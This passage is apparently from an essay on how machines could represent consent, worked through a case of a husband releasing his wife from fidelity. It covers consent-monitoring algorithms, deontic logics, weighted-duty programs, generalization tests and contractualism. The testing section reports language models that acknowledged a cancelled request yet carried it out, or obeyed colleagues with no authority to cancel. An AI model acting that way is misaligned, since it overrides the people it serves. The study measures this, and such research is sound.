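3. Before acting, the agent runs the first algorithm and, if it needs consent, the second. If the owner agrees, the program adds the new norms to L. The agent may state a goal that differs from its real one, so the model leaves room for insincerity.
4. To monitor an active consent, the program checks whether it expired unused, whether anyone broke an agreed norm, whether the parties fulfilled all the norms, and whether anyone withdrew. It makes these checks in that order and stops at the first that applies.

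### How the model detects a breach by Facebook

Apeiron and colleagues illustrate the model with a case from the AI Incidents Database. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature proposed names for the faces in users' photos. Its first version allegedly stored biometric data without consent, violating an Illinois biometric privacy law.

In the model, the user owns the photo and the account. The norms in force at the start forbid Facebook to scan the photo, to store biometric data from it or to delete the account. The user then agrees to the scan:

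```
Authorisation: ⟨User, Facebook, uploaded ∧ ¬accountDeleted,
                ⟨scanned, photo⟩⟩
Commitment:    ⟨Facebook, User, scanned, tagSuggested⟩
```

Facebook may scan the photo from the time the user uploads it until the user deletes the account. After scanning it, Facebook must suggest a tag. Neither norm covers storage, so the original ban on storing biometric data still applies, and Facebook breaches it by storing the data. Encoding consent as a single fact, such as "the user consented", would not distinguish scanning from storing.

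If Facebook scans the photo but suggests no tag, it breaks its commitment and the consent becomes violated. If the user deletes the account before the scan, the consent becomes unrealised. If the user changes the relevant setting before the scan, the consent moves to the Renegotiate state.

However, the monitoring algorithm checks only the norms in N. Suppose Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and also stores the data. It has complied with both agreed norms, so the algorithm as printed marks the consent as honoured, even though storing the data breaks a general ban in L. To catch this breach, a builder has to check both sets or write the ban on storage into the agreement.

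### Ana and Ben in the model

This encoding only illustrates how the model could apply to a marriage. Ben is about to spend a month in Lisbon. He tells Ana, without being asked, that she may sleep with Carl while he is away if she tells him by the end of the next day. Ana accepts. For the moment, the builder lists Ana's fidelity as a resource that belongs to Ben, and L forbids her any action that affects it.

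```
Authorisation: ⟨Ben, Ana, benLeft ∧ ¬benBack,
                ⟨sleptWithCarl, fidelity⟩⟩
Commitment:    ⟨Ana, Ben, sleptWithCarl ∧ nextDayOver, toldBen⟩
```

| What happens | State of Ben's consent | Does Ana wrong Ben? |
|---|---|---|
| She sleeps with Carl while Ben is away and tells him the next morning | Honoured | No |
| She sleeps with Carl's brother | Still active | Yes, because only the general ban covers the brother |
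| She sleeps with Carl for the first time after Ben is back | Unrealised from Ben's return | Yes |
| Ben withdraws on Friday, and she sleeps with Carl on Saturday | Renegotiate from Friday | Yes |
| She sleeps with Carl while Ben is away and hides it | Violated | Yes, by hiding it |

In the last row, Ana had permission for the sex and broke only the rule that she tell Ben. The label "violated" does not show which rule she broke, so a machine that judges conduct should report that too.

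`nextDayOver` is needed because the model treats a commitment as broken whenever its condition is true and the promised result is not. Without a deadline, a check at midnight, after Ana had slept with Carl but before she had told Ben, would mark the consent as violated. That state is final, so telling him at breakfast would not change it.

The order of the monitoring checks causes another problem. Suppose Ben withdraws his consent at six in the evening, Ana sleeps with Carl at nine and tells Ben at breakfast, and the machine runs its checks only at noon the next day. The authorisation has not expired and Ana has kept her commitment, so the algorithm marks the consent as honoured and never reaches the check for withdrawal. Moving that check to the top would not be enough, because the machine's description of the world lists what is true but not when it became true. The description would be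 the same if Ben had withdrawn at eleven, after the act. The machine has to run the checks after every event or keep a dated record.

*Anumati* (2026), a consent model for software agents, keeps a versioned record to which agents can only add entries. A model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach, verified that the model's specification satisfies seven safety properties (roughly, that certain bad things never happen) and two liveness properties (that certain good things eventually happen).

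The deadline also creates a loophole, because either party can withdraw. Ana can sleep with Carl on Saturday and withdraw from the agreement on Sunday morning. The consent then moves to Renegotiate, the machine removes the consent's norms from L, and her duty to tell Ben disappears with them. The builder would have to keep duties that have already arisen in force after a withdrawal.

If Ana had asked Ben first, the model would also require her to state a goal and commit to achieving it. This requirement suits a company that offers a service in return for scanning photos. But if Ana's stated goal is a pleasant evening and the evening is dull, the algorithm marks Ben's consent as violated.

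### Ben as an owner

The encoding works only if Ben owns something that Ana's act affects. If the builder makes him the owner of access to Ana's body, the results are unacceptable. The model gives each resource one owner, so when Carl's software looks up who must consent to Carl having sex with Ana, the algorithm returns Ben. Ben could then authorise Carl without the algorithm checking whether Ana agreed. Ana would also need Ben's permission for anything else that affected the resource, such as a medical examination.

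Listing fidelity as a separate resource that belongs to Ben leaves Ana in charge of her own body. But each action in the model affects at most one resource, so the builder has to enter a single night as several actions, including one that affects Carl's body and another that affects Ben's resource. The ban in the Facebook example also applies to everyone except the owner, so if the builder copies it, Carl violates Ben's right just as Ana does, although Carl promised Ben nothing.

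Apeiron and colleagues list group ownership as future work. Joint ownership would not answer the objection, because Ben would still own a share in Ana's fidelity.

### Ben as the person to whom Ana made a promise

If Ben's claim comes from a promise, it doesn't require him to have a property right in Ana. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) writes a promise as ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, which means that A owes y the action α once condition φ holds. Ana's promise could be ⟨Ana, Ben, married, refrain⟩. On the paper's definition, only Ben, anyone he has named to decide the matter, and anyone the governing policy authorises have standing to release her. Rank is irrelevant, so Ben's mother cannot release Ana unless Ben has asked her to decide. If Carl reports that Ben doesn't mind, his report doesn't release Ana, but it is a reason to ask Ben.

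The model of Apeiron and colleagues already has commitments among its norms, so L could hold Ana's promise. The main change would be to the first algorithm, which looks only for owners. A version for Ana's case might run as follows:

```
who_must_consent(R, t):
    list the owner of each resource that t affects
    add everyone to whom R has made a promise that t would break
    remove R and anyone who has already authorised R to do t
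```

The result is Carl and Ben for Ana, but only Ana for Carl. This is correct if the duty of fidelity is a promise between spouses and nobody owns anybody else.

The builder would also have to redefine consent as a waiver, which removes the duty and so leaves Ana nothing to infringe. In the published definition, consent removes the consequences of infringing a norm.

Under the data protection rules that *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) uses as software requirements, people can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. But a release from a promise is often final. For example, a lender who forgives a debt can't demand the money next month. Ben might mean "until I say otherwise" or "you are free of that promise for good". In the first case, he can revive Ana's duty by withdrawing his consent, but in the second, she would have to promise again. The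 record needs to include which he meant, and if he never said, the builder has to choose a default.

### Logics of powers and waivers

Logicians have used dynamic logic to study acts that change the rules. It has formulas of the form [a]φ, which means "after action a, φ holds". Van Eijck and Ju (2016), in *Modelling Legal Relations*, attach a table of claims to each situation. Some actions change the facts and others change the table. An agent may do something only if nobody has a claim that the agent refrain from it.

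In the marriage example, the table starts with Ben's claim that Ana not sleep with Carl. Ben's waiver deletes that entry, so "after Ben waives, Ana may sleep with Carl" is true, provided nobody else has such a claim against her. The order of events matters, as in van Eijck and Ju's example of a train passenger, who may board after buying a ticket but not before.

Van Eijck and Ju assume that all agents can give up their own claims and that no agent can change the claims others hold against them. Ana therefore cannot release herself, which closes the loophole about telling Ben. But they also let all agents impose new duties, so Ben could revive his claim even after a final release, and could create claims against Ana that she never agreed to. *Modeling dynamics of legal relations with dynamic logic* (2024) takes the same approach but adds a function to its models that specifies each agent's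 powers. A builder could use this function to let Ben create only claims that rest on a promise. The paper also presents a sound and complete calculus, whereas van Eijck and Ju had only conjectured that their axioms were complete.

The logic also covers knowledge. In one example, Bob is having a heart attack and Anne, a doctor, has a duty to help him, but she does not know it until somebody tells her. However, the logic has no direct way to represent a husband who waives his claim and tells nobody. Ben's waiver changes the table in every situation that Ana considers possible, so if she knew that he had the claim, she automatically knows that he has given it up.

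Dong and Roy (2021), in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, define powers by what people are able to change. Let D stand for Ana's duty to Ben, and let ⟨a⟩φ mean that someone can perform action a now and that φ will hold afterwards. If D holds:

- Ben has a power over D if ⟨a⟩¬D is true for at least one of his actions.
- Ben has an immunity against Carl if [a]D is true for all of Carl's actions.

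This definition separates being able to change a duty from being allowed to change it. Suppose Ben promises his sister that he won't agree to an open marriage without talking to her first, then agrees to one with Ana anyway. He breaks his promise, but his consent still releases Ana from her duty to him. Older logics that define a power as a permission to change someone's duties cannot describe this case. eFLINT, a programming language for writing norms that a computer can process, makes the same distinction, according to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025). Dong and Roy also allow a third party to change what two others owe each other, as a registrar does by marrying them. A court could likewise end Ana's duty by granting her a divorce, even without Ben's consent.

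Writing a waiver takes some care in Dong and Roy's system, which ranks situations by how well Ana meets her obligations to Ben. Before the waiver, situations in which she does not sleep with Carl rank higher. If Ben's waiver reversed the ranking, Ana would have a duty to sleep with Carl. If it deleted the comparison, she would still have a duty not to, because she has not slept with Carl so far and, as Dong and Roy acknowledge, their logic makes everything true in a situation obligatory when that situation is comparable only with itself. The waiver therefore has to leave both outcomes among the best, which requires more than the two component actions in their main example, where a parking officer either confirms a violation or does not.

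Fidelity is also a standing duty, not a single task. Van Eijck and Ju require agents to fulfil every duty to act in the very next step, which rules out deadlines such as "tell me by tomorrow". *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) adds time to a logic of what agents "see to", and can express both persistent duties and Hohfeld's powers. A builder who wanted all these features would have to combine several logics.

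### Testing

Apeiron and colleagues demonstrate their model on nine variants of the Facebook case. The main limitations they name are that they have not built it into a real multi-agent system or studied it with users. Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, plans a user study that would compare the model's outcomes with the outcomes people expect. Other plans cover consent among more than two agents and degrees of severity for violations.

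A master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, tested the model in simulations of agents that share resources. The simulations used three agent personas and varied how sensitive the agents were to consent. The thesis also examined whether large language models could reason with the model. Its abstract gives no figures. Because the simulations concerned resource sharing, they are more relevant to Ben as an owner than as someone to whom Ana made a promise.

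Wei and colleagues tested six language models on promises, though not with this consent model. In their scripted workplace chats, an assistant promised one person that it would do something later, such as book a room once the agenda was final. Somebody then cancelled the request. Each model ran up to 1,440 episodes, of which 1,080 counted towards the results.

Without instructions about who may cancel, the models made two opposite errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the person who was owed it had cancelled directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol never did this, but they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, when a colleague who had no right to cancel it did so. In other episodes, the person who was owed the promise cancelled it, and a colleague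 then said to go ahead after all. Five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs.

A sentence stating who may release a promise reduced the larger models' mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B's overall rate of dropping promises without proper authority fell from 64% to 37%. The same sentence barely changed how often the smaller models acted on promises that no longer held. Of the information Wei and colleagues supplied, only a record of whether the promise was still owed reduced that error. When five models kept such a record themselves, the error disappeared in four of them. For gpt-6-luna, the record raised accuracy from 49% to 83% when combined with a paragraph on who may cancel.

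These were office tasks, and the assistant had made the promises itself. A machine advising Ana would have to track a promise between two other people, probably from partial conversations. Still, the results support treating consent as an event, because models lost track of what people had already said even when they had the rule.

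## Deriving the verdict from general principles

If Ana's duty to Ben comes from a promise, a machine may not need a rule about adultery. General rules against breaking promises, deceiving people and hurting them might already produce the right verdicts. This fits a common view, quoted at the start of LibreTexts' *Sexual Ethics*, that "there is no morality intrinsic to sex" and that the moral rules for other human relationships apply to it too. Primoratz (2001), in *Sexual Morality*, uses "liberal" for the related view that valid consent is enough to make a sex act morally legitimate. Ana and Carl both consented, so a liberal who thinks Ben has a complaint must find its source outside the sex act, for instance in Ana's promise.

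### Wasserstrom's argument

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom applied this approach to adultery in his essay *Is Adultery Immoral?* (1975). He looked for features of adultery that are also wrong outside marriage, and found two main ones:

- Ana breaks a promise. This is prima facie wrong, which means wrong unless something more important outweighs it. Ben may also have found it hard to be faithful, and may have managed it only because he thought that Ana was doing the same.
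- Ana deceives Ben. Affairs often involve lies and secret meetings. There can also be a deeper deception about feelings. If people take sex as a sign of love, Ana may mislead Ben or Carl about whom she loves, even if she never lies about where she was.

In an open marriage, all of this can be absent. Ben has released Ana from her promise, she tells him what she does, and everyone understands what she feels. Anyone who still thinks she does wrong needs another argument.

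Wasserstrom considers the argument that exclusivity holds couples together because it makes each spouse the other's only permitted source of an important pleasure. He replies that the argument shows only that exclusivity is useful. McKeever (2020), in *Why, and to What Extent, Is Sexual Infidelity Wrong?*, adds that exclusivity may drive a couple apart if one of them badly wants to sleep with someone else, in which case the same argument would favour sex outside the relationship. Rhode, in the extract from Stanford Law School, reports that the limited evidence on open marriages and polyamorous relationships suggests they compare favourably with monogamy in some respects.

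### Promise, deception or hurt

McKeever tests hurt, deception and broken commitment separately. In her main example, Sarah has lived happily with her partner Chloe for some time. At a conference in Rome, Sarah has sex with a stranger, and Chloe never finds out. The table lists this case with three others from the same paper.

| Case | Hurt | Deception | Broken commitment | Does the partner have a complaint? |
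|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah in Rome | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sarah tells Chloe in advance and goes ahead without her permission | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone freely agrees to an open relationship but is upset when the partner has sex with another person | Yes | No | No | No |
| A possessive boyfriend is upset that his girlfriend talks to a male colleague | Yes | No | No | No |

Only broken commitment matches the last column. A machine that tested only for hurt would permit every secret affair and side with the possessive boyfriend. McKeever argues that hurt is evidence of a wrong, and that when a person's hurt is reasonable, it is because someone has wronged them.

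Deception usually makes infidelity worse, but not always. McKeever observes that Sarah's cheating could seem more callous if she did it in front of Chloe than if she did it discreetly. A machine that added a fixed penalty for deception would wrongly rank the discreet cheating as worse.

McKeever's main correction to Wasserstrom is to speak of a commitment rather than a promise. Couples often make no explicit promise, but a commitment may be tacit and rest on convention.

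A builder might use the general rule that X wrongs S if X promised S not to do A, X does A, and S has not released X. This rule avoids the dispute about how to define adultery because it does not mention sex or marriage. But its last condition still depends on consent, so the machine needs a record of who released whom.

### Weighted duties

A machine with several general principles needs a way to settle conflicts between them. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, began with a program called JEREMY, whose only principle was to produce the most pleasure. For each person an act affects, the user rates how pleasant or unpleasant the effect would be, from 2 to −2, and enters its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies each person's two numbers and adds the results.

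Anderson and colleagues do not discuss adultery, but their formula can be applied to the example. Suppose the night is very likely to be very pleasant for Ana and Carl, which gives each of them 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If Ana keeps it secret, Ben is not very likely to find out but would be very upset if he did, so his score is −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 and the total is 2.8. If Ben agreed but is very likely to feel somewhat unhappy, his score is −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 and the total is 2.4. JEREMY therefore ranks the secret affair above the one Ben agreed to.

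Anderson and colleagues moved on from this theory because it can sacrifice one person's rights to the greater good of others. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven prima facie duties, including keeping promises, avoiding harm and doing good. Ross relied on intuition to resolve conflicts between duties, but they built MedEthEx, a program that learns from ethicists' answers which duty should prevail. It advises health workers whose patients refuse treatment.

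A closely related case concerns a machine that reminds a patient to take medicine. Taking it on time would make the patient a little more comfortable, but the patient doesn't want to. Should the machine notify a supervisor? Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, reconstruct the scores as follows:

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
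| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

On the view that the Andersons adopt from two medical ethicists, the right answer is not to notify.

MedEthEx reaches such answers by subtracting one option's scores from the other's. Anderson and colleagues trained it on four refusals and used the same four cases, reversed, as examples of wrong answers. The differences below are the right option's scores minus the wrong option's, listed in the order harm, good and autonomy.

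| What the patient refuses, and why | Right option | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept the refusal | −4, −4, 3 |
| Medicine that would only relieve some symptoms, because of untrue rumours about its safety | Accept the refusal | 0, −2, 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again to persuade him | 2, 2, −2 |
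| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, because of depression | Try again to persuade him | 0, 4, −2 |

From these cases, the program learned that one option is better than another if at least one of four conditions holds:

- Its autonomy score is higher by at least 3.
- It is behind by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on good and 1 on autonomy.
- It is ahead by at least 1 on harm and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.
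- It is ahead by at least 3 on good and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.

In the medication case, not notifying is ahead by 4 on autonomy, so it wins under the first condition.

Autonomy here is one of three scores, and a large benefit can outweigh it if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous. But accepting a fully autonomous refusal always scores 3 more on autonomy than trying again, so the verdict is to accept it even if the patient will die. In a driving example from *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015), autonomy is more easily outweighed. If a driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, the car should take control, although this overrides the driver.

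Hooker and Kim object that the weights would have to change with the number of people who benefit. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit scores +1, violating the manager's autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh the total, but only −2 if there were one shareholder. It is hard to see why her autonomy should matter more when more people would profit from violating it.

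MedEthEx checks for minimum differences between scores, whereas this objection assumes that it adds them up. Anderson and colleagues also reject simple linear weights, and their scale stops at 2, however many people benefit. But somebody still has to decide what score 10,000 shareholders should get, which raises the same difficulty. The training cases don't help because each involves a single patient, who is also the person the treatment would benefit.

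To use this method for Ana, a builder would add a score for keeping promises. This is only an illustration, since the published systems have no such case. If Ben has not agreed, sleeping with Carl might score −2 on promises and refraining 2. If Ben has released her, both options score 0. His consent therefore removes the promise from the comparison before the weighing starts, rather than competing with the other weights. If he agreed reluctantly, his unhappiness would still count under harm.

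GenEth, a later program by Anderson and Anderson, could help find the missing score. It detects when an ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, and the ethicist must then add a feature or widen a scale. Suppose Ana is open with Ben whether or not he agrees, and he is equally upset either way. If the ethicist enters only deception and hurt, the two cases get the same scores, so she contradicts herself by calling just one of them wrong. She can resolve the contradiction by adding the broken promise as a feature.

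Anderson and Anderson, among others, would bar machines from deciding where there is no consensus. They expect consensus in many areas, since people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. By that reasoning, consensus is less likely on adultery, which concerns how people treat one another. Under this policy, a builder could train the machine on affairs that nearly all ethicists condemn, but the machine would have to leave judgments about open marriages to the user.

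### Plans that everyone could adopt

Hooker and Kim want to avoid intuition altogether. They argue that moral intuitions are inconsistent and respond to irrelevant cues, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence for the last point is indirect. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite compares ethicists' behaviour with their beliefs and does not test their intuitions.

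Hooker and Kim's alternative starts from the idea that people act for reasons. An action plan has the form C ⇒ A, where C lists the conditions the agent regards as sufficient reason for action A. A shoplifter's plan might be "if I would like a new watch and can get away with stealing one, I will steal it". Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the moral agent and ask which plans a programmer may ethically put into a machine.

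Under the generalization principle, an agent must be able to believe rationally that the reasons for the action would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. For agent a, the condition is:

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here ◇ means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", and ∀x means "for every agent x". The shoplifter's plan fails because, if everyone stole watches whenever they could get away with it, the shop would lock the watches up and the shoplifter could no longer get away with it.

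An agent cannot pass the test by adding irrelevant details. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. Few ambulance drivers are in that exact position, so the plan seems generalizable. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his real reason is that he is in a hurry, and using the siren for that reason fails the test.

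The joint autonomy principle forbids plans that interfere with other people's plans. Two plans interfere if their conditions can hold at the same time and the action in one prevents the action in the other. Suppose you plan to cross the road if no cars are coming. I interfere with your plan if I pull you back when the road is clear, but not if I pull you back when a car is coming, because you never planned to cross in front of a car.

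Hooker and Kim use this principle to reject the score of −2 for notifying the supervisor. The patient may prefer that the machine keep quiet, but Hooker and Kim write that "a preference is not an action plan". Notifying the supervisor does not prevent the patient from doing anything. They also assume that notifying is more beneficial, so their principles favour it, contrary to the answer in the Andersons' example.

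### How consent enters the other person's plan

To show what consent does, Hooker and Kim change the case so that a patient loses some privileges if the supervisor hears of a missed dose. The derivation runs as follows, with simpler letters than theirs:

1. Let c mean that the patient has given informed consent to notification, m that the patient took the medicine on time, and w that the patient wants to use the privileges.
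2. The machine's plan is c ∧ ¬m ⇒ notify. It notifies the supervisor only if the patient consented and missed the dose.
3. A patient who took the medicine can plan m ∧ w ⇒ use the privileges. This cannot collide with the machine's plan, which requires ¬m.
4. A patient who missed the dose can plan ¬c ∧ ¬m ∧ w ⇒ use the privileges. The condition ¬c is there because nobody can coherently agree to lose the privileges in some situation and also plan to use them in it.
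5. This second plan cannot collide with the machine's either, because one requires c and the other ¬c. The machine therefore violates nobody's autonomy.
6. If the builder drops c from the machine's plan, leaving ¬m ⇒ notify, both plans can apply at once. Notification then interferes with what the patient planned to do.

Consent therefore has no weight in this system. It changes what the other person can coherently plan, so that the interference never arises.

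The condition in the fourth step is that the patient "has given" consent, and the derivation does not mention withdrawal. Suppose Ana agrees to have sex with Carl and then changes her mind. If her earlier consent still counts, the derivation implies that her plan to stop is incoherent and that Carl does not violate her autonomy by continuing. This is unacceptable, so c has to mean that she has consented and has not withdrawn her consent.

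### Does secret adultery interfere with Ben's plans?

Hooker and Kim do not discuss marriage, so applying their principles to Ana and Ben is only an illustration. Suppose Ana plans to sleep with Carl without Ben's agreement and hide it from him. Ben would strongly prefer her to be faithful, but the sex itself does not prevent him from doing anything.

Hiding the affair could interfere with one of Ben's plans. Suppose he plans to leave if Ana is unfaithful. Her silence about the affair prevents him from leaving, so her plan seems to conflict with his. But if his plan is to leave if he finds out, the two plans never conflict, because he doesn't find out as long as hers works. Ben himself may never have distinguished these two versions of his plan. Hooker and Kim do not analyse interference, and their examples of violated autonomy, which are coercion, injury, suppression of a person's rational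 faculties, and death, do not include deception.

The principle also misses a complaint about conditional consent. McKeever points out that someone may agree to sex with a partner on the understanding that it is exclusive. Ana's secret affair leads Ben to have sex with her when that condition no longer holds. A test for blocked plans will not detect this, because the affair does not prevent him from having sex with her.

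The generalization principle works better here. Ana's plan is roughly "if I want to sleep with someone else and my spouse trusts my promise enough not to find out, I will do it". If every spouse did this, nobody would trust promises of fidelity, so Ana could not rely on Ben's trust. Restricting the plan to Carl or to the month when Ben is in Lisbon would not help her, since those details are not her real reasons.

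This verdict depends on a prediction about human behaviour. McKeever cites an estimate from 2000 that 50% of Americans and 42% of British people aged 16 to 45 had been sexually unfaithful, yet people make and rely on commitments to be faithful. These figures don't support Ana if she argues that trust would survive even if everyone cheated, because they count anyone who has ever been unfaithful, while the test imagines everyone cheating whenever they want to and can hide it.

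An open breach is harder to rule out. Suppose Ana tells Ben on Friday that she will sleep with Carl on Saturday, Ben objects, and she goes anyway. If everyone did this, promises of fidelity would become worthless, but Ana could still sleep with Carl for the same reasons. A defender of the test can reply that she is relying on something her promise helped to secure, such as Ben's own faithfulness. If that is among her reasons, her plan fails the test. Hooker and Kim accept that a human has to identify an agent's real reasons, so the machine could not settle this by itself.

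| Case | Joint autonomy principle | Generalization principle |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has released Ana | No interference | Passes |
| Ben has not, and Ana hides it | Depends on how Ben's plan is worded | Fails |
| Ben has not, and Ana tells him first | No interference | Fails only if she is relying on what her promise secured |

Ben's release affects both columns. It becomes a condition of Ana's plan, and promises would keep their value even if every released spouse had affairs. Any plan Ben has to leave would also have to include the condition that he has not released her. If nobody knows whether Ben agreed, a plan conditional on his release gives Ana no sufficient reason to go ahead until she finds out.

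Two further results may be unwelcome. Hooker and Kim hold that preventing an unethical act does not violate the agent's autonomy, as when someone stops a bicycle thief. If Ana's secret plan is unethical, Ben would not violate her autonomy merely by stopping her, for instance by hiding her car keys. Hooker and Kim allow that such coercion may be wrong for other reasons. Their utilitarian principle also requires the agent to choose the most beneficial of the plans that pass the other two tests. If the open breach passes those tests, the verdict depends on whether Ana and Carl gain more than Ben loses.

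### What people would agree to

Contractualism is a third way to derive the verdict. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems base decisions on agreements that the people concerned would endorse under the right conditions. Real negotiation among many people takes a lot of time and resources, so the system would approximate its outcome with methods that need less of both, and put in more effort when accuracy matters more. For instance, it might apply a familiar rule to a routine case and simulate a negotiation for an unusual one.

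It would be a serious mistake for a builder to treat the output of such a simulation as consent to sex. Suppose that Ana is asleep and a machine with a good model of her correctly predicts that she would agree to sex if Carl woke her. If Carl has sex with her without waking her, he rapes her, and the accuracy of the prediction is no defence.

Only Ana can waive her claim against Carl, and predicting that she would agree does not waive it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point in the 1970s when he objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Ana may also refuse Carl for a bad reason or no reason, so the contractualist question of what reasonable people would accept doesn't settle whether he has her permission. Even if she had promised to have sex with him on Saturday, he would not have her permission if she didn't want to when Saturday came, so an imagined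 agreement can't give him permission either.

Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient because they cannot ask, and waiting could kill the patient. Carl can ask Ana, and waiting until morning would do no serious harm. If Ben is on an expedition without a phone, Ana cannot ask him, but she can wait too.

Defenders of contractualism have a good answer, which is to apply hypothetical agreement to rules and leave individual acts to actual consent. Almost anyone who considered the matter would want a rule that nobody may have sex with them unless they actually agree. Contractualism then supports the requirement of actual consent rather than replacing it. The proposal of Levine and colleagues fits this answer, because approximating agreement is worthwhile only when real agreement is hard to get. Asking Ben is easy, so a system of this kind should normally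 ask him.

They can also point out that Ben's position differs from Ana's in the example with Carl. Nobody touches Ben's body, and he would be waiving a promise. People do sometimes act on a predicted release from a promise. If Ana promised to water Ben's tomatoes and it rains all day, she can reasonably skip the watering without phoning him, because his answer is easy to predict and a mistake would do little harm. A mistake about fidelity could end the marriage, and Ana is badly placed to predict Ben's answer because she wants it to be yes.

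### Cases the principles decide badly

A general rule about promises does not explain why the promise of exclusivity matters more than others. McKeever notes that Sarah might break commitments to Chloe all the time, for instance to do more housework or to visit Chloe's mother on Sundays. A machine that scored all broken promises the same would judge these as serious as the night in Rome. The score would have to reflect what exclusivity means to each couple. Some couples are exclusive for religious reasons, some because they are jealous, and some have never thought about why.

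On McKeever's summary, Weaver and Woollard think exclusivity is justified if both partners see sex as tied to emotional intimacy and decide to limit erotic love to each other. McKeever doubts that sex must have the same meaning on every occasion. In her example, Clive and Jemima both believe all sex is emotionally significant, and agree to be monogamous for that reason. Clive then has drunken sex at a party and discovers it meant nothing to him. If the commitment depended on the shared belief, he might think the commitment has lapsed. The rule about promises gives a clearer answer: he needs Jemima to release him. McKeever likewise argues that if a couple decided on exclusivity together, they should also decide together to end it. But that gives each partner a veto, so one may stay bound for years by a promise whose original reason has gone.

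Couples who never discussed exclusivity cause the most trouble. Suppose that Ana and Ben are not married, have been together for six months and have never raised the subject. Ana sleeps with Carl. Applied to this case, the approaches give different answers:

| Approach | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Rule about explicit promises | Ana has broken no promise |
| Rule that includes tacit commitments | She has broken one if convention supplies it |
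| Weighted duties learned from ethicists | No verdict unless ethicists agree on such cases |
| Hooker and Kim's generalization principle | Depends on whether her reasons rely on a commitment that Ben takes for granted |
| Contractualism | Depends on what the two would have agreed to |

Weaver and Woollard argue that the current norm of monogamy covers erotic love relationships in general, married or not, and that many couples see their wedding vows as formalising a norm they already follow. If this is right, Ana and Ben probably had a tacit commitment. But McKeever points out that one partner may have assumed the relationship was not monogamous. She concludes that the wrong is easier to assess, and likely to be more serious, when the couple has explicitly committed to exclusivity.

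A builder can make convention the default and let evidence about the couple override it. The machine then needs information about the convention in Ana and Ben's community and how long a couple must be together before it applies. General principles about promises don't provide that information. A language model trained on many people's moral judgements might, but what most couples assume is weak evidence of what Ana and Ben assumed.

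## Learning the judgement from examples

People often know whether a rule applies without being able to state the rule. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a deli, where a customer who wants a glass of tap water can usually go straight to the counter, but one who wants to buy a soda has to queue, even if both would take the same time to serve. Similarly, if Ben told Ana "do what you want" and slammed the door, most people could say whether he had agreed, though few could define agreement. A builder could collect many such judgements and train a machine to predict them, instead of writing a rule about adultery.

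Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) point out in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that learning from examples also spares the builder from having to list exceptions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, add that using a large collection of other people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own moral views. The researchers still decide whose judgements to collect.

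### How the training works

The training data are pairs of a situation s, described in a few words, and a judgement j that somebody made about it. For any situation, the model gives each possible judgement a probability p(j | s). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) presume that Delphi, the best-known system of this kind, learned roughly this way, by maximising the sum of log p(j | s) over all the examples.

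Suppose that 100 people judge the situation "sleeping with another man with my husband's agreement", and that 55 call it wrong and 45 call it okay. If p is the probability the model assigns to "wrong", training maximises 55 log p + 45 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.55, so the model learns the share of people who called it wrong. Talat and colleagues argue that such a model should be expected only to imitate the population that supplied the judgements.

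The split disappears if the machine reports only the likelier verdict. Suppose all 100 people call the act wrong when the husband has not agreed. The machine then outputs "wrong" whether or not he has agreed, although his agreement changed 45 people's verdicts. A builder who wants the output to reflect consent should therefore keep the probabilities.

This kind of system gets its context only from the words that accompany the action in the input, and fills in everything else from patterns in the training data. If the input is only "a married woman slept with a colleague", the model's answer reflects whatever the people who judged similar sentences assumed about her husband. A logic program also needs an assumption when nobody knows whether Ben agreed, but its builder chooses that assumption and can read it in the code.

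### The Delphi experiment

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021 as a paper and a public website. Users typed in a situation and received a short verdict such as "it's rude". The site received over four million queries, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021).

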